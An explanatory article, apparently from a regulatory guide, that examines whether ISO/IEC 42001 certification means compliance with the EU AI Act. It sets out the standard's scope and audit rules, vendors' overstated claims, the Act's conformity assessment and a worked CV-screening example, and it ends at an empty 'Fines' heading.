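# Does ISO/IEC 42001 certification mean compliance with the EU AI Act?

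## What are ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and what does a certificate attest?

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. A certificate to it does not satisfy the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, although some vendors and consultants say or imply that it does. The Act's heaviest duties concern individual AI systems, and a certificate about how an organisation works does not replace the checks that the Act prescribes for those systems.

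### The standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like the older ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risk and reviews its work, rather than the properties of a product. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services can apply it, whatever its size or sector.

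The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition, contains their full wording. Under clause 4, an organisation must define its context: the purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, its role in relation to them, the parties with an interest in them, and the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

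Clause 6 contains most of the substance. The organisation sets criteria for which risks it will accept, assesses how its AI could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, and chooses how to treat the risks. It also defines a process for assessing how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and repeats the assessments at intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures.

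Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine headings, including data, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle and relations with suppliers. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. Most of these controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires it to "define and document verification and validation measures" for an AI system and to specify criteria for their use, but doesn't set a figure for how accurate the system must be. Control A.7.4 goes further by requiring the organisation to ensure that its data meet quality requirements, though the organisation sets those requirements itself.

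An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It determines which controls it needs, compares them with the list to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and adds its own where the list falls short. It then records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with the reasons for including or excluding each control. It can justify excluding a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. A customer who wants to know what a supplier's certificate covers therefore needs to see this statement as well as the certificate.

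The organisation also sets the scope of its management system. Under Clause 4.3, it must consider its context and the requirements of interested parties and put the scope in writing, but the clause sets no minimum share of the business to cover. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that the "organisation" can be a single department. A bank could therefore certify the team behind its customer chatbot and leave out its credit-scoring models.

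### Certification and accreditation

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations itself. ISO says that external certification bodies do this, and that nobody may use its logo in connection with certification. A certification body is an auditor, usually a private firm, that an organisation hires to examine its management system. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) in India, oversee these auditors.

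Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is recent. UKAS ran a pilot with seven certification bodies in a first group and 12 in a second, and its assessors observed audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. UKAS gave its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to BSI, the British standards and certification company. BSI announced it in November 2025, together with one from the Dutch accreditation body RvA. Certification bodies can issue certificates without accreditation, and ISO cautions that a lack of it does not by itself make an auditor disreputable. Buyers can look up a certificate in CertSearch, an international database that lists only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

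Two further standards contain the rules for auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all management system certification, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria AIMS* (2026) make both compulsory for the bodies NABCB accredits. The clauses appear in NABCB's checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

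According to that checklist, each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience with AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and a record of earlier audits. The audit team must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI. To protect impartiality, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on their management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. It also may not outsource the certification audit.

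These conditions are serious, but the bar for AI expertise is fairly low. An individual auditor needs only one year of AI-related work, provided the team as a whole covers the technical areas in scope. For up to two years after the year of publication, a prospective team leader can also substitute experience from three information security audits for the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required.

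The certification cycle normally lasts three years and begins with a two-stage initial audit. In the first stage, the auditors review, among other things, whether the client's processes for regional and regulatory requirements are suitable, and they use the result to choose the evidence they will examine in the second stage. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit takes place in the third, before the certificate expires.

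The auditors also check the scope the client has chosen. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that this scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. On a natural reading, this means the client can't leave out awkward steps of a system it includes, but it doesn't have to include every system it has.

### What the certificate attests

A certificate attests that an independent auditor found that the organisation's AI management system, within the stated scope, conformed to ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the organisation has identified the controls that its risk assessment shows to be necessary, and whether it has achieved the objectives it set for the management system. For a customer or an insurer, the certificate is useful evidence that someone in the organisation is responsible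 for AI risk and that the organisation follows a procedure when things go wrong.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that a particular AI system is accurate or fair. Auditors check against the standard's requirements, which set no performance threshold for AI systems. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. The auditors can establish that the company assessed the software's impact on applicants, defined validation criteria and kept records of the results. They can report a nonconformity if the company ignored its own criteria, but the standard gives them no error rate or fairness measure for judging whether those criteria were too lax.

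The rules on access to information also suggest that the audit assesses a management system rather than a product. Before the audit, a client can declare that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive for the auditors to see. The audit goes ahead if the certification body decides it can audit the management system adequately without that material. A product test could hardly work if the client could withhold such material. The AIQI Consortium considers that a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational, as long as it can show evidence of the necessary policies and procedures.

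One of the audit objectives in ISO/IEC 17021-1 is to determine whether the management system can ensure that the company being audited meets applicable legal requirements. A note directly below this objective reads, "A management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit." The auditors therefore examine whether the company has a method for identifying its legal duties and acting on them. They do not judge whether it has fulfilled those duties for any given system, so the certificate does not attest that it has.

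The rules for certificates and advertising also distinguish certification of a management system from certification of a product. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body must contractually prohibit clients from referring to their certification in a way that implies a product is certified. It must also act against misleading references, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the certificate. Advertising software as "ISO 42001 certified" therefore conflicts with these rules, whether or not it also breaches EU law.

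### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties depend on risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, distinguishes four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.
- High risk: systems that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.
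- Limited risk: systems such as chatbots, for which the Act mainly requires transparency.
- Minimal or no risk: most other systems, for which the Act sets few or no specific duties.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment.

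Duties under the Act also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that uses the tool is a deployer. ISO/IEC 42001 uses different roles, in which "AI deployers" are a kind of "AI producer" and users fall under "AI customers". The role a company records in its management system therefore does not determine its role under the Act.

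Most of the Act's high-risk duties fall on providers and apply to each system separately. They cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to the consolidated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), for example, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the particular system complies. A provider with ten high-risk systems must meet these requirements for each one, whereas a single ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might cover all ten or none of them. Article 17 adds an organisational duty by requiring providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. This is the Act's closest equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001, but its purpose is to ensure compliance with the Act itself.

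The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. Guides that give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems are out of date, but several other duties already apply:

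| Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on the first eight prohibited practices; measures to support AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties of Article 50, including the marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
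| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |

The AI literacy duty is lighter than it was at first. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

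A conformity assessment is the Article 43 procedure in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act before it is sold or used. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request to help apply EU product law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities treat whoever meets it as meeting the legal requirements it covers, until someone shows otherwise. This rule is called the presumption of conformity.

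Some of the Act's vocabulary overlaps with ISO's, which makes the two regimes easy to confuse. IEC (2025) calls the certification of AI management systems a "third-party conformity assessment activity". That is correct in ISO's terms, but certification is not the Article 43 procedure, for which the Act has its own designated assessors. Similarly, the European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not make it a harmonised standard. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the Estonian standards body EVS tells customers that the standard "does not replace laws or regulations". EN 18286 is the European standard written for the quality management system in Article 17.

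## Who says that the certificate means compliance, and on what grounds?

The claim comes mostly from firms that sell consulting, software or audits related to ISO/IEC 42001. They rarely say outright that a certificate equals compliance with the AI Act, and more often predict a legal effect for the standard or put a percentage on how much of the Act it covers. Others use softer words such as "readiness", which buyers can easily read too much into.

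### Claims of legal effect

The strongest claim about regulators appears in CertPro's *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, an undated page from a firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 programmes. CertPro says several member state authorities "have informally indicated" that certification supports a presumption of compliance for the quality management system. It names no authority, gives no date and cites no document, so readers can't check the claim. Informal remarks couldn't create a presumption of conformity anyway, because that depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal.

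CertPro is more cautious elsewhere on the same page. It answers "Not fully" when asked whether certification satisfies the Act's conformity assessment, and it lists CE marking and registration in the EU database as separate duties. It also misstates the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of turnover, when the Act sets it at €35 million or 7%, and gives an outdated start date of August 2026 for most high-risk duties.

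A 2025 blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly describes EU policymakers as "quietly receptive" to the standard. It gives no source for this either.

Pyralink, a consultancy, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "primary candidate" for a harmonised standard and says that conformity with it "is expected to provide a presumption of conformity". ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, likewise expected the standard to become the benchmark for the AI Act, after which regulators would accept a company's ISO audit trail "as default proof". But the Commission cited a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system in October 2026. ISMS.online's prediction was also too broad, because an audit trail for a management system would not prove that a CV-sorting tool is accurate enough.

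The certification body DQS suggested that "mandatory implementation of new standards such as ISO 42001" could soon be on the agenda, but the Act does not make such standards mandatory.

Another consultancy, Halenza Consulting, comes closest to saying outright that certification means compliance. In *AIMS according to ISO 42001*, it tells companies that a management system built to the standard will ensure that they use their AI applications "safely, ethically, and in compliance with the law". The page lists the AI Act among its topics. A good management system may make lawful use more likely, but it can't ensure it.

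Some companies make milder claims, which are easier to defend because they don't promise compliance. KPMG offers help to "demonstrate regulatory readiness", with the AI Act as its example, and the vendor Auditbahn writes that the standard "aligns with" the Act's requirements. In *Get ahead of EU AI Act requirements*, the auditing firm A-LIGN tells customers that certification puts them "on the path towards compliance".

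CSQA, an Italian certification body, goes further and tells organisations that by adopting the standard they can "demonstrate compliance with many of the AI Act's requirements", including risk management and transparency. It credits the text to the Italian standards body UNI. Records from a management system could be part of the evidence, but not all of it, because these requirements apply to each AI system individually.

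### Claims about overlap

*ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, a guide by Braidwood last updated in June 2026, gives two figures that look more exact. Braidwood is the chief executive of Glacis, which sells logging and evidence software for AI compliance. According to the guide, ISO/IEC 42001 covers "approximately 70-80%" of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and certified organisations achieve compliance 30–40% faster than those that start from scratch.

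Braidwood doesn't explain how to calculate either figure, but its guide compares the standard and the Act in six areas. Braidwood finds high alignment in four (risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight) and partial alignment in the other two (technical documentation and logging). Counting only the first four gives 67%, and also counting each partial match as half gives 83%. The published range lies between these results, so it may be a rough summary of the comparison, though Braidwood doesn't say that it is.

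The choice of areas affects the result even more. Braidwood says the percentage refers to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the comparison omits Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where a standard without performance thresholds helps least. Braidwood also names conformity assessment, database registration and post-market monitoring as gaps. Adding these three to the six areas and counting them as unmet lowers the share to between 44% and 56%.

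The ratings are a matter of judgement. Braidwood sees strong alignment on data governance, but *EU AI Act vs ISO 42001* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), written for the compliance software company SureCloud, lists the Act's data governance duties among the main gaps a certified company will find.

Modulos, a vendor of AI governance software, gets a far lower figure by counting the controls in its own product. The product's control sets for ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act share nine system-level controls (8% of the AI Act set) and no organisation-level controls.

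This doesn't show that the true overlap is 8%, because a count of this kind depends on how the vendor words its controls. Two vendors could describe the same work and report very different percentages. One might write a single broad control, such as "assess and treat the risks of each AI system", and apply it to both the standard and the Act. The other might split the same subject into narrow controls, such as one for risks to fundamental rights and one for the Act's rules on testing, and find that many of them fit only the Act.

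A high percentage would be of limited use to a provider anyway, because a provider that meets four-fifths of the requirements for a high-risk system still can't lawfully put it on the market. The remaining fifth might also be the most expensive to meet.

The claim about speed has even less support. Braidwood reports no sample of companies or measured times, and the guide's five references are the standard, the Act and official material about them. It is also unclear whether the comparison includes the time spent getting certified. If it doesn't, the certified company may have done some of the work earlier. Existing risk records and trained staff could plausibly save time, but Braidwood shows no basis for the figure of 30–40%.

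### Certification announcements

Newly certified companies tend to advertise a commercial benefit rather than a legal one. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release of 6 October from a Malaysian technology company, promises that corporate clients can "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that would otherwise take months. It presents the certificate as a "compliance foundation" for expansion into "tightly governed international markets". The press release never mentions the AI Act, but a European customer could easily assume that the Act is one of the obstacles the certificate removes.

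That customer would be taking a risk, since the certificate may not cover the product it is buying. A customer that uses a high-risk system also has its own duties as a deployer, such as monitoring how the system works and arranging human oversight. Few-Wiegratz points out that a deployer cannot use a contract to transfer to the provider duties that the Act places directly on the deployer. Skipping the vendor review could leave the customer without the information it needs to fulfil those duties.

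Other companies claim less in their announcements. Airship (2026), a customer-experience software company, said on 14 October that its certification would help clients "streamline procurement". CMiC, a construction software company, made no claim about the AI Act when it announced its certificate in September 2026. OneAdvanced, a British software company, names the Act under the heading "Regulatory readiness", but promises only that its governance structures "are designed to meet evolving requirements". The software developer Agiliway tells clients whose products fall under the Act that its development process already has a structure "aligned with those regulatory expectations". This may be true of the process, but the client, as the provider, remains responsible for the finished system.

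### Why the belief is plausible

The standard and the Act cover many of the same subjects, so a manager who compares only the headings would see a match. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #10* (2024), a commentary by the law firm, gives logging as an example. Both texts call for automatic records of events while an AI system is running, which can include the date and time of use. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, as long as it keeps them while the system is in use. The Act requires high-risk systems to have logging capabilities throughout their lifetime. These capabilities must help to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the logs must be kept for at least six months.

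Some people also reason by analogy with information security, where many companies already have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and customers often accept it as evidence of good security. According to Golonex's *ISO 42001 Isn't Compliance*, executives reason that if an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate demonstrates sound security, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must demonstrate compliant AI. The industry encourages the comparison. In its 2025 post, ISACA invites readers to "Think ISO 27001 for AI", although it adds that the standard "will never be your legal shield". TÜV NORD, the certification body behind *From an information security management system to an AI management system*, advertised a webinar in September 2026 that presented ISO/IEC 27001 structures as a foundation for an AI management system and the AI Act as the reason to build one.

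The two standards share a structure, so the advice to extend an existing system is sensible. But the analogy fails when a customer's requirement differs from a legal one. Few-Wiegratz reports that corporate buyers increasingly ask suppliers to have their AI governance certified. A certificate can fully satisfy these buyers because they set the requirement. A sales team that has seen this work several times may well expect a regulator to accept the certificate too.

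Early legal commentary also gave the belief some support. DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (11 January 2024), published when the Act was still a draft, called the presumption of conformity "one of the most obvious incentives" for adopting ISO/IEC 42001. The firm attached two conditions, that the European standards bodies adopt the standard and that its reference appear in the Official Journal. This was a reasonable forecast at the time. The European bodies have since adopted the standard, but its reference has still not appeared in the Official Journal.

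DLA Piper was less careful in other passages. Its introduction said the standard was expected to be adopted in Europe "and therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard", as if adoption guaranteed that status. Its conclusion dropped the conditions and described ISO/IEC 42001 as a tool for "ensuring [organisations responsible for high-risk AI] benefit from the presumption of conformity". Someone who read only the conclusion would have mistakenly believed that certification means compliance. Eight months later, the title of Hordern (2024), *Implementation of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 standard as AI Act compliance facilitator*, used a weaker term, which implies only that the standard helps with compliance.

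### Who denies the claim

Many firms in the same market reject the claim. Few-Wiegratz advises companies to treat the certificate as "a commercial signal, not a legal one" and not to present it to customers, regulators or notified bodies as compliance with the Act. Bright Defense's *EU AI Act Pushes ISO/IEC 42001 Into AI Compliance Planning*, updated in September 2026, attributes much of the interest in certification to the Act but says the standard does not replace it. Despite the figure of 70–80%, Braidwood also says certification does not satisfy the Act.

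Freshfields took a more qualified position in July 2024. Its lawyers thought that following the standard would often help and "in some cases might actually suffice" for particular requirements. But they warned that authorities might not accept compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as compliance with the Act, even where the two overlap. They also listed subjects that the standard leaves out, including the EU declaration of conformity and the ban on practices such as social scoring. The standard requires an organisation to find out whether such bans apply to it, but does not prohibit the practices itself.

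Some firms take different positions on different pages. DQS, which raised the prospect of mandatory implementation, states elsewhere that the standard "does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act". ISMS.online, which expected regulators to accept an ISO audit trail, says on another page that a certificate for a standard not listed in the Official Journal is "a credibility lift, not a legal shield". The pages may have different dates or writers, but a customer who finds only one will get an incomplete picture of the firm's view.

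The denials can also be overstated. ISMS.online's *Why Can't ISO 42001 Certification Replace CE Marking* correctly explains that a certificate cannot replace the CE marking, which a provider puts on a high-risk system to declare that it meets the Act. It then says that a medical AI vendor lost access to the EU market in 2024 after relying on process audits. It names neither the vendor nor the authority involved, and the AI Act's high-risk duties cannot have been the reason, because they did not yet apply.

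Both sides have commercial interests. Consultants and certification bodies earn money when companies seek certification, so they gain when it is closely associated with the Act. Those who stress the gaps often sell something to fill them. SureCloud and ISMS.online offer software for managing both frameworks, law firms advise on the Act, and Glacis sells the automatic logging that Braidwood identifies as typically the largest gap. Even so, the denials are more credible, because anyone can check them against the standard and the Act. DQS's statement carries some extra weight because DQS is a certification body and would profit from the opposite message.

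No survey appears to show how many companies believe that a certificate means compliance. Golonex sees the misconception "taking root among mid-market leadership teams", and ISMS.online's *Does an ISO 42001 Certificate Truly Shield You* refers to "many organisations" that have relied on certification as a safety net. Few-Wiegratz writes that people "frequently" conflate the standard and the Act. None gives a figure. ISACA cites a 2025 industry benchmark in which 76% of organisations planned to pursue frameworks like ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can want a certificate to satisfy its customers without believing that it means compliance.

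## What legal effect does the certificate have under the AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect of its own under the AI Act. The Act never mentions the standard, and the certificate gives a provider neither a presumption of conformity nor a shorter procedure. The records behind the certificate can still serve as evidence. The relevant rules are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial consolidated text of the Act.

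### The presumption of conformity

Under Article 40(1), a high-risk AI system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 40*). These requirements are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, mainly Articles 9 to 15.

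The certificate falls short of Article 40(1) because that provision concerns the conformity of AI systems, whereas the certificate attests to how an organisation works. The quality management system required by Article 17 is a special case because Article 17 is in Section 3.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard, which must be written in response to a request from the European Commission. The Commission says it requested a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the system the Act requires.

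The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal either. Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law. Even if the Commission did cite ISO/IEC 42001, the presumption of conformity would apply only to the requirements the standard covers, which could include little of Article 15.

The presumption depends on meeting a cited standard, not on holding a certificate. A provider can therefore benefit from it without hiring a certification body, and a certificate to a cited standard would only be evidence that the provider had met that standard.

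Authorities can also rebut the presumption of conformity, but according to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to them. Without the presumption, a provider has to demonstrate conformity itself when an authority makes a reasoned request. Under Article 74, providers must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets. Authorities can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other methods have proved insufficient.

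The Act gives legal effect to one kind of outside certificate. Under Article 42, a system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The Act contains no similar presumption for AI management system certificates, although legislators could have included one.

### Conformity assessment

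Article 43 prescribes different procedures for different systems:

| High-risk system | Procedure | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | Internal control under Annex VI | No |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
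| Annex III, point 1, if the provider has not applied them or has applied only part of them | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Procedure in the relevant product law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Most of the Act, including Article 43, does not apply directly to products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery.

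Under internal control, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It also checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. No outside body has to approve the result before sale, although the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to more Annex III systems.

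Annex VII is much more demanding. It requires the provider to submit its quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system to a notified body. The notified body can require further tests, and it must carry out tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data sets, and as a last resort it can inspect the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, by contrast, can go ahead even if the client withholds source code or raw data.

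For some products under Section A of Annex I, the product law lets a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't count for this purpose.

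### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider of such a system must use a notified body if it has not applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. A company that sells emotion recognition software and has applied only ISO/IEC 42001 must therefore use a notified body, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard.

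The reason seems to be that self-assessment needs agreed criteria. A provider that has applied harmonised standards can check its system against technical rules that the Commission has reviewed. Without them, the provider would be judging its system by its own interpretation of the law, so the Act requires assessment by an outside organisation, the notified body. A provider that has applied only part of a standard must also use the notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the duty to use the notified body covers only the restricted part.

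The provider can normally choose any notified body. For systems intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

### Two kinds of certificate

Buyers could confuse ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with the ones that notified bodies issue. Under Article 44 and Annex VII, a notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" if it finds that a particular AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It also approves the provider's quality management system and then audits it periodically.

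A notified body's certificate is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I systems, and the notified body can extend it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace it because the certification body has never assessed the AI system against the Act.

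Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they won't have an Article 44 certificate. A customer who asks a recruitment software company for its "AI certificate" may receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the company has no other. The document to ask for is the EU declaration of conformity.

### Example: a certified company sells CV-screening software

Suppose a company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its whole development team. In January 2028, after the high-risk duties start to apply to Annex III systems, it begins to sell CV-screening software in the EU. The software is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". By setting up the certified management system, the company has already done some of the work needed to comply, but it still has to do much of the work on the software itself.

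#### Requirements for the software

Article 9 requires a risk management system for the software. The company already has a risk assessment and a treatment plan, but it chose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act instead requires it to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The company must also test the software before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. If the software is likely to affect applicants under 18, such as those applying for apprenticeships, the company must consider possible harm to them.

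Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the software to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The management system provides a process for setting data quality requirements, but it doesn't show that these data are good enough. If the company trained its model on applications for engineering jobs in the United States, it would have to examine whether the model is suitable for a hospital hiring nurses in Portugal. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and act against them.

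Article 11 requires technical documentation before the software goes on sale. Annex IV lists the contents, including the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the software's accuracy for specific groups, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A certified company probably has many of these records, but it still has to fill any gaps and assemble them into a file that shows the product meets the Act. Smaller companies can use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce.

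Under Articles 12 to 14, the software must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and its instructions must tell employers how accurate it is, what could affect its accuracy and how to oversee it. Recruiters must also be able to interpret and override its output. The management system may assign responsibility for meeting these requirements, but a policy on human oversight is of little use if recruiters see only a ranking that they can't interpret or change.

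Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't give an error rate either, but an authority, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, can decide that the company's own criteria were too lax for software that affects people's careers. The software must also resist manipulation, such as hidden text that an applicant puts in a CV to raise their score. The company may have identified this risk to get its certificate, but under the Act it must also show that its protection works.

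#### The quality management system

The certificate helps most with Article 17, which lists 13 aspects of the quality management system. A certified company should already have much of what it needs for some of them, such as staff responsibilities, resources, record-keeping and data management.

Other aspects are specific to the Act. The company needs a strategy for regulatory compliance that covers conformity assessment and later changes to the software. It also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities, and a way to meet each requirement of Section 2 that harmonised standards don't cover. It can add all of this to its existing management system, and these additions, rather than the certificate, may then make the system satisfy Article 17.

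#### Steps before sale

Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the company follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It doesn't need a notified body, but it must carry out the assessment and can't substitute the ISO audit. If it later makes a substantial modification to the software, it must repeat the assessment, regardless of the three-year certification cycle.

The company must then complete three formalities, none of which the certificate supplies:

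- Under Article 47, it signs an EU declaration of conformity for the software and keeps it for ten years. By doing so, it assumes responsibility for compliance. Because CVs contain personal data, the declaration must also state that the software complies with EU data protection law.
- Under Article 48, it adds the CE marking. For software supplied digitally, this can be a digital marking that users can easily reach through the interface.
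- Under Article 49, it registers itself and the software in an EU database, most of which is public. The entry includes the software's purpose, a basic description of how it works, its instructions and a copy of the declaration. The form has a field for a notified body's certificate, where there is one, but none for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Distributors must check for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions before reselling the software. Importers must also verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. Neither has to check for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

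#### Duties after sale

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the software performs throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires monitoring, but the company needs a monitoring plan specific to this product, and that plan forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

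Under Article 73, the company must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that led the software to reject women unlawfully could qualify. The company would have to report the breach as soon as it established that the software had caused it or probably had, and within 15 days of learning of the breach. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

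The company can build on its existing incident procedure but has to add these deadlines. Staff also need to know that, until they have informed the authorities, their investigation must not alter the software in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team used to fixing faults quickly could easily make this mistake.

### The certificate as evidence

Standards, including harmonised ones, are voluntary under the Act. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements of Section 2 and list the "other relevant standards and technical specifications" it applied. ISO/IEC 42001 can go on this list.

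The records are more useful than the certificate. If an authority asks how the CV-screening company dealt with bias, the company can produce its impact assessment, its validation results and the minutes of the meeting at which managers accepted the remaining risk. Records made during development are likely to be more convincing than a report written after the authority asked. The certificate shows that an independent auditor has examined the management system that produced these records.

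The Act doesn't specify how much weight an authority should give an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An authority could reasonably treat the certificate as a sign that the company is well organised and still conclude that its software is unlawful.

### Deployers and companies without high-risk systems

An employer that uses the CV-screening software is a deployer, and its duties apply whether or not it or its supplier has a certificate. Under Article 25, the employer would become the provider if it put its own name on the software or substantially modified it. It could also become a provider if it took a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't high-risk and changed its intended purpose to ranking job applicants. In either case, the employer would have to meet the provider's duties even if its management system were certified.

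A company with no high-risk system has fewer duties, mainly on prohibited practices, AI literacy and transparency, and these don't depend on certification either. A provider that concludes its system in an Annex III area is not high-risk under the Article 6(3) exception must still register the system.

### Fines

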